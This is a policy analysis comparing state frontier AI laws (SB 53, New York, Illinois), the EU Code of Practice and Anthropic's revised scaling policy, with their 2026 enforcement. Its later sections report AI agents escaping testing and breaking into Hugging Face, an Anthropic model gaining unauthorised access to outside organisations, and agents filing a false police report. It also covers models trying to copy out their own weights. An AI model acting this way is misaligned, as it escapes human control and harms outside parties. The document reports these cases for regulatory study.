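Levi and colleagues nevertheless call the result an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "common state-level regulatory model". The second description fits the duties better. A company has to deal with three agencies, but not with conflicting standards for what a safe model is, because none of the states sets one.

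Because the laws share text, a requirement added by one state can help the others. If a company uses the same framework everywhere, the auditor it hires for Illinois will also be checking the document that California requires it to follow. A published finding that the company broke its framework could prompt an investigation by California's Attorney General, who has no audit under California law to rely on. New York's office may also pass confidential incident reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share them securely between states.

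States that share statutory text also share its mistakes. A developer with $400 million in revenue is exempt from the framework duty in all three states, however dangerous its model is. A break-in by AI agents that injures nobody may not be reportable in any of them. If New York had kept its June bill, legislators elsewhere could have compared a state that bans unreasonably risky releases with one that only requires disclosure. Instead, they will mainly be able to compare deadlines and, from 2028, the effect of an audit.

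Illinois also tried to preserve its audit requirement in case federal rules are adopted. A developer may satisfy the state's act by meeting a federal standard that Illinois has designated, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits. New York's similar provision covers only incident reporting. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had so far been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

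Illinois is good evidence that a template's content can change after its first version. California and New York had both dropped audits, and Illinois enacted them within about a year. New York may follow. In May 2026, before its amended act had taken effect, Gounardes introduced a bill that would add a yearly outside check on whether companies follow their frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

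That bill would go further than Illinois in two ways. The reviewer would have to point out where a framework needs more clarity and detail to judge compliance, which would address the vagueness that the 2025 assessment found in companies' policies. From 2029, companies could hire only state-accredited reviewers, and the state could bar a reviewer's staff from taking jobs with developers for a time afterwards. But the bill would not restore the ban on unreasonably risky releases that Gounardes had proposed in 2025.

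## The EU Code of Practice as a separate test

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share so much text that they are closer to one test of the prototype claim than to three. The European Union provides a separate test because it acted in a different order. Its legislators first passed a binding duty to control the risks of advanced models, and independent experts then spelled out how a company could meet it. By then, most leading developers had already published scaling policies.

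### A duty in the Act, a method in the Code

The duty is in the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and covers AI across the economy. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model is among the most capable and that harm from it could spread across the EU. A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. It must

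- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it,
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use,
- report serious incidents without undue delay, and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act has no revenue test, so it can also cover developers too small for the American framework duties.

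Article 55 contains no capability thresholds and names no specific safeguards. The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to show companies how they could comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and signing is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

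A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says signatories will gain "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must demonstrate compliance another way, in practice by designing its own measures and persuading the Commission that they are adequate. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission can fine a signatory for unsafe practices only if it shows that the signatory broke the Act.

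Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic signed too. Meta refused because it said the Code would hold back innovation, and it accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's list of signatories includes none of the large Chinese developers.

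### What a signatory promises

The Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: biological weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text along with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting.

A signatory training a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon needs a safety framework that divides this risk into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has already reached. The framework makes if-then commitments by describing the safeguards each tier would require, and it includes the company's estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

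During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. Before release it does a full assessment, in which it works out how an attack might happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or users find ways around the filters.

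Under Measure 4.2, the company may then go ahead with development, release or use of the model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall the model. This resembles the pause in Anthropic's 2023 policy, though Measure 4.2 also covers risks that the company can reasonably foresee becoming unacceptable soon.

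Independent evaluators should test the model before release, and a company that used none must justify this in its report to the AI Office. There are exceptions for models no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, and for companies that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second case is a real possibility, given how hard Karnofsky found it to recruit reviewers. After release, the company must give enough outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

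The company also writes a model report, which explains in detail why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions the risk would no longer be acceptable. The report must include all relevant test results and, for each test, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The company updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

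Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A breach counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas under SB 53 it counts only if someone is.

### Who decides what is acceptable

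The Code includes all six steps of codification in some form, but on several of them the standard comes from the company.

| Step | What a signatory must do | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Give the AI Office the full framework; publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The company decides first whether publication is needed |
| Follow it | Implement the framework and review its own compliance at least every 12 months after release | The company's framework |
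| Cover set topics | Assess four named risks and any others it identifies | The Code |
| Meet an outside minimum | Use state-of-the-art methods; protect the model against named types of attacker | The Code, but it sets no maximum level of risk |
| Let outsiders check | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions; report to the AI Office | The Code |
| Stop if safeguards are missing | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The company first; the Commission can challenge it |

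Publication is the only step where the Code requires less than SB 53. Mistral, a signatory, had still not published a full safety framework in July 2026. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have the framework, but the public can't check whether it does. Under SB 53, the public can read a large developer's framework, at least in redacted form.

The Code clearly goes further than California on the duty to stop, but the company itself defines, justifies and applies the acceptance criteria that determine when it must stop. The chapter sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. A company could set its tiers high, or decide that modest filters are enough, and then truthfully report that it had found the risk acceptable.

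It would have to defend that decision to somebody, though. The framework must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. SB 1047 would have let a court compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its peers, and the Code requires more than matching them. A signatory can rewrite its framework, but the new version must meet the same standard, and the signatory has to send it to the AI Office with a record of what changed and why. So a company can't escape Measure 4.2 simply by deleting the inconvenient parts of its policy.

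Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all weakened their own promises to pause, but they also signed the Code, and Measure 4.2 makes no exception for what competitors are doing. One of these companies might argue that the risk from its own model is acceptable because a rival would release a similar model anyway, but it would have to justify that argument to the AI Office, which seems hard to do.

The Code's weak point is timing, because the AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. It receives the model report by the day of release, and may accept the full version up to 15 business days later if it thinks the company is acting in good faith. The Commission will therefore usually be judging a model that people are already using.

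The Code is more definite on security than on acceptable risk. Each signatory must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also include insiders, including senior researchers and AI models that try to copy out their own weights. Only two months earlier Anthropic, the company with the oldest scaling policy, had dropped sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard because it decided it could not achieve that level of protection. The Code lets companies phase in the protections as models become more capable.

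CSET, a technology policy think tank at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". This counts against the critics' prediction that officials would simply copy what companies had written.

### What scaling policies could and could not have caused

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first scaling policy, so scaling policies did not prompt the Act. This makes Europe a useful comparison with California, where the legislature cited company practice in explaining SB 53.

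The history of Article 55 is less clear. The 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023, three months before Anthropic's policy, the European Parliament asked that developers of what it called foundation models be required to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The special category for systemic risk emerged from the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023, and by then the negotiators could have read both Anthropic's policy and METR's post. So the idea of making developers assess and reduce risk came before scaling policies, but the policies could have had some influence on the final wording.

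The stronger case for influence rests on the Code's method. Its capability tiers, safeguards for each tier, tests triggered by computing power, safety margin, named class of attackers and public-style record of changes all appear in Anthropic's policies, and none is in Article 55. The Act also required the AI Office to take account of international approaches when helping to draw up codes of practice, and the chapter cites that requirement when it lists the four risks. By then, companies from several continents had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

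The Code's resemblance to scaling policies and the drafters' opportunity to borrow from them don't prove that they did. In their statement, the drafters credit several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and do not mention scaling policies. Some of the method also has an older source, since adding safeguards until the estimated risk is acceptable is more or less the nuclear industry's method, which Campos had accused scaling policies of ignoring. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the rules on who inside a company answers for risk reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

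The Code is probably best read as a hybrid that takes its sequence of steps from ordinary risk management and its capability tiers from scaling policies. It only partly answers Campos's objection. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", much like the "unlikely" that Campos had complained about.

The drafts give some idea of how feedback changed the code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained sixteen commitments on systemic risk and had dropped the performance indicators that outsiders might have used to judge whether a company met them. Its drafters said they had mainly streamlined, clarified and simplified the text. The final chapter has ten commitments, but the drafters merged several, so the number matters less than what happened to particular ones. Independent outside assessment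 and protection of staff against retaliation were separate commitments in the third draft. In the final text, outside evaluation is part of other commitments, and not retaliating against staff who report dangers is one example of what a "healthy risk culture" might look like.

The chairs evidently thought the law protected whistleblowers too little, because their statement asked the AI Office to set up a channel for them. The AI Office has since launched one, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. SB 53 goes further for the employees it covers by giving them rights against their employer.

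The EU case supports part of the prototype claim. Experts who had to turn a broad duty into instructions took a workable method from what companies had published, or at least arrived at a very similar one, and strengthened it. The Code also includes a duty to stop, which all three American states left out.

Yet legislators in California and New York could read the same policies. The difference was that Europe already had a law in force. In Maxwell and colleagues' terms, Europe had already done most of the campaigning for a law, so good voluntary rules could no longer persuade anybody that one was unnecessary. Companies also had a reason to accept the Code's detailed instructions, because the alternative was an open-ended duty with large fines. The policies seem to have worked best as prototypes where nobody needed them to bring about a law, which is less than their advocates hoped for in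 2023.

The Code has since influenced company frameworks in turn. A November 2025 company framework hosted by METR (2025) uses the Code's terms. Under it, the company compares results with "systemic risk tiers" and proceeds with development only when it deems the risk acceptable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The Commission can demand documents, test models itself or have others test them, and order a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

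The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, while SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a measure, the Commission normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

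The EU's simplification package, known as the Digital Omnibus, has so far not delayed the start of enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. It did postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028.

Staff may be a tighter limit than legal powers, because a few dozen officials can't check many claims that a risk is acceptable. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's chairs had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. They had also written the chapter assuming that only five to fifteen companies would fall under it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

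Civil society groups have made the same point. In November 2026 The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, including through fines and market removal. In their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

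The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one, mostly companies that had not already been in informal contact with the office. In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models "in extreme cases".

The first serious cases concern AI agents that escaped from testing in the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where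 they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

These cases will probably depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, which has little to do with the Code. Both escapes happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission has no jurisdiction over them. People familiar with the matter, cited by Stanciuc, argue that a company can still break the Act by failing to assess its risks properly during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it lists a model's development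 among the sources of risk that a provider must address. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

The answer also matters for Measure 4.2, in which signatories promised to stop development as well as release when the risk is unacceptable. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, a signatory that keeps training a model past its own risk limit would break its promise but perhaps not the law, and the duty to stop under EU law would begin only when the model is released.

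## Laws that hold companies to rules they write themselves

In Europe, a company that signs the Code of Practice needs a safety framework that is at least state of the art, and it may have to defend the level of risk it considers acceptable to a regulator. American state laws require less. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow its frontier AI framework but can rewrite it without an official's approval. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. Critics can object that such a law adopts the form of a scaling policy but leaves its substance as voluntary as before.

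Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until specialists have tried and failed to get past its filters. On 1 March it has such a model, but the filters aren't ready. If it releases the model anyway, it breaks the law and risks a fine of up to $1 million. If it first deletes the promise from its framework, it can release the model the same day, and it has until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

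The duty to give reasons helps because a company can no longer drop a promise quietly. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company can't go on advertising a promise it has deleted. But under these rules a company can still legally drop a promise, even though doing so is embarrassing.

The objection matters most for promises about the future. A company that already runs good filters has little reason to delete the rule requiring them. But a promise to stop requires almost nothing of the company until the day it applies, and the company can remove it the day before.

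### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its whole scaling policy. It had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that this language is gone from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

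Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Its reason is that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

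| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model significantly helps expert-backed teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-backed hackers |
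| People rely heavily on models that could sabotage their work | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and get an outside review | A strong argument that nobody, including top-tier states and the company's own chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

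Anthropic had previously committed to some of the items in the third column. According to Williams and Freund, security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic had also promised that once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer promises this.

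Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards, and Anthropic grades itself on them. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones.

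Anthropic can therefore publish a finding that the risk is high and carry on without breaking its policy. If it justifies going ahead partly by what other developers are doing, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. In that case its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report; otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

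Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither rule applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is when people most want someone to stop.

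How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old pledge was. A footnote in the second version of the policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle. In their view, the main change is that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards it could relax if its rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

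They also write that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. Legislators who thought a company had bound itself to stop had less reason to write a duty to stop into law, which matters for the claim that these policies are prototypes for regulation.

### The separate document for the law

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its scaling policy. The law's duty to follow a framework probably never covered the old pledge, because Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to a footnote in the new policy, "catastrophic risk" there refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and separate compliance frameworks deal with the definitions in laws such as SB 53.

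Even if Anthropic had left its pledge to pause in its voluntary policy and then broken it, California would have had to show that the compliance framework contained the same pledge or that the company had misled the public. This arrangement is sensible in one respect, because a company can try out an ambitious rule in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time the experiment fails. But the law doesn't necessarily hold a company to the document that advocates of scaling policies had in mind.

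Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy without explaining why. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still includes both, so Anthropic has to address them in the framework the law requires.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the reader who cited the EU Code and the state laws against him described Anthropic as just the first company to change its policy so that it could follow it without binding itself. The reader asked how existing regulation differed from the kind that would have prevented the change.

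California's law sets no minimum that a company can't lower. The EU Code comes closer, but the Commission had no power to enforce the Act's duties on these models until August 2026, and Measure 4.2 lets the company define acceptable risk. To stop Anthropic from weakening its old promises, a law would have had to contain their substance or require the company to get permission before weakening them.

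A ban on weakening would have had drawbacks, because some of Anthropic's early rules were poor. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself, at the level set in 2023, did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and it made that threshold a checkpoint that triggers further tests. It also stopped requiring tests every three months because that schedule led teams to test often instead of improving their tests. Under a ban, both rules would have stayed in force until a regulator agreed to drop them. Companies would also learn to promise as little as possible, since they would need a regulator's approval to take a promise back.

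### GovAI's assessment and the later versions

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favorably. They reason that Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more. They prefer the last option and credit Anthropic for keeping its existing safeguards and reporting on internal models.

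They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny, perhaps from a regulator, and reporting high risk will not cause the same alarm. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

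They worry less than others partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That view is reasonable, but it counts against the old policy as much as it excuses the new one. If informed observers didn't expect the company to keep its most important promise, the promise showed little about whether a duty to pause was workable.

Anthropic has since adjusted the policy in both directions, according to the record of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In early April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy does not require a delay, and described this as mostly a clarification. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, the policy requires a review only if a report covers a model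 at the research threshold and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version.

In July Anthropic narrowed employee access to its complete Risk Reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read them, but now the company must share them with at least 200 people. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version. Its voluntary rule on publishing policy changes is stricter than California's. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 allows 30 days after a material change to a framework.

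### How much there is to enforce

A law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks is only as good as those frameworks. The best evidence on their quality comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The researchers, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

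| Part of the assessment | Median company | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, such as who can veto a release and who audits the decision. Companies could copy these arrangements from older industries without waiting for better science. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

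Most policies contained almost nothing about looking for unknown dangers. No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. For the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

These scores come from critics. One of the researchers, Campos, attacked scaling policies in 2023, and the benchmark follows a risk management scheme that he and others had proposed. The scores also measure what companies wrote, not how well they carry it out. SaferAI's team conceded that low marks may be natural in such a young field. But the gap between the median company and its peers' combined best practice doesn't come from judging a young industry by the nuclear industry's standards.

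The vague wording matters more now that breaking a framework is illegal. SaferAI's team found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A regulator would find it hard to show that a company had broken such a promise. The team also noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework under SB 53.

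A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones gives their lawyers a good reason to prefer weak promises. Suppose one company promises four weeks of outside testing before each release and allows only three, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and spends two days on it. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the first was much more careful.

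### Enforcement in 2026

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under it, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the allegation might become the first test of the law, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied. In September the group made its second complaint, about missing risk assessments. It could not sue for SB 53's penalties itself, because only the Attorney General can.

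In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation over the break-in at Hugging Face, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

The suit rests on two older laws. The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe experiments are one.

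Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while it removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

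One allegation is that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 was meant to make this illegal if the policies are part of the company's published framework. A breach of SB 53 could in principle also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state can more easily argue that OpenAI misled people, since it can do so without settling what the framework required.

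The older laws are more useful than SB 53 because a judge can order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, while SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

The investigation also showed how little information the state receives under SB 53. The law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so the state had to begin its inquiry without a report from the company. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

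Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups used the same older law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If they succeeded, a general consumer law would do what legislators left out of SB 53, but granting that request would be a big step for a court.

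### Pauses that no state law required

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused, delayed or restricted some of their work this autumn, although no state law required it. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improve.

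Anthropic made this decision nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. This is decent evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without committing in advance. It also suggests that a leading company can slow down by itself for a few weeks without falling too far behind, though not that it could do so for the years that Karnofsky thought the strongest security might take.

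The companies chose when to stop, for how long and what would count as a good reason to resume. A legal duty to stop could have set a condition for resuming, such as an outside test of the new safeguards. OpenAI stopped after its containment had failed, whereas an if-then commitment is supposed to take effect before the harm. California's investigation was announced the month OpenAI paused, so the company may have faced legal pressure even without a legal duty to stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

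### Whether publication tightens the rules

Defenders of the state laws can reply that a policy with legal force is a first step, because regulators, courts and rival companies can compare published policies and press for better ones. This argument has some merit. SaferAI could score the twelve policies only because companies had published them, and its list of best practices is close to a draft of a minimum standard. SaferAI also complained that outsiders could not tell a sensible revision from a weakening of the policy without a record of changes and the reasons for them. SB 53 now requires large developers to give those reasons whenever they materially change their frameworks.

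Regulators have begun to ask for more, though comparisons of the frameworks don't seem to be the main reason. California called for baseline standards after the summer's incidents. Gounardes's new bill in New York, which would require reviewers to point out vagueness, responds more directly to the published policies.

Courts can also use what companies publish. Bonta's case against OpenAI depends on the difference between the company's public assurances and its conduct, and it would be much weaker if OpenAI had never described its safeguards. But a company can reduce this legal risk by improving its conduct or by saying less. SB 53 limits how little large developers can say by requiring them to cover ten topics, but it doesn't require them to be specific about any of the ten.

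Some of the commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on its competitors. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at a similar cost. Its remaining duties to delay also depend on what it knows about other developers, and it admits that it will often know too little to tell whether those duties apply. Laws that make every large developer publish its safeguards could supply some of that knowledge. They supply less about models a company hasn't released, because the summaries of internal risk that developers send to California are confidential.

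## What AI companies asked for while the rules were being written

SB 53 lets each large developer decide what its safety framework promises. Anthropic had asked California for this arrangement fourteen months before Newsom signed the law. In a letter about SB 1047 to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) proposed requiring companies to publish a safety policy, but said the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it".

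The match suggests shaping, meaning influence on the content of a law, but doesn't prove it, because legislators might have reached the same arrangement on their own. "Shaping" also covers kinds of behaviour that deserve quite different judgements.

### Advice, self-interest and weakening

When a company asks legislators to change a bill, it is sometimes supplying expertise, for instance by pointing out that nobody could run a test the way the bill describes it. Sometimes it prefers a rule it already meets, which costs it little and may cost its competitors a lot. Sometimes it weakens a rule so that it will have to do less. These look the same from outside, since in each case a company writes to a legislator and a clause changes.

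SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract people who were still dealing with the incident, and SB 53 allows 15 days. Anthropic's argument could be useful advice from a company that runs AI systems, or a respectable excuse for a longer deadline.

The best way to judge a company's request is to compare it with what the company already does. Honest advice should sometimes go against the company's interests, and people with no stake in the matter should find the reasons for it convincing. A company that only wants rules it already meets will support a bill up to the level of its current practice and oppose anything stricter. A company trying to weaken a rule will ask for less than it already does or has promised to do, and has more reason to ask in private.

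Anthropic later backed the Illinois act, which requires incident reports within 72 hours, so it evidently found the shorter deadline acceptable by 2026. But the act counts far fewer events as incidents than SB 1047 did, which makes quick reporting easier.

### Anthropic's changes to SB 1047

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic refused to support SB 1047 as it stood but promised support if legislators made every change it listed. It mainly wanted to deter disasters by punishing companies afterwards. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its safety policy, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the policy in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor policy had contributed to the disaster would share the liability,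 even if somebody else had misused the model.

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | What SB 53 did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leave the content of the policy to the company | Leaves thresholds and safeguards to the company, but sets ten topics |
| Publish a redacted policy and keep the full copy for five years | The same |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | The same, with 24 hours for imminent danger |
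| Limit whistleblower rules to employees | Limits its special protections to employees in safety roles |
| Create no new state agency for frontier models | Gives the work to existing offices |
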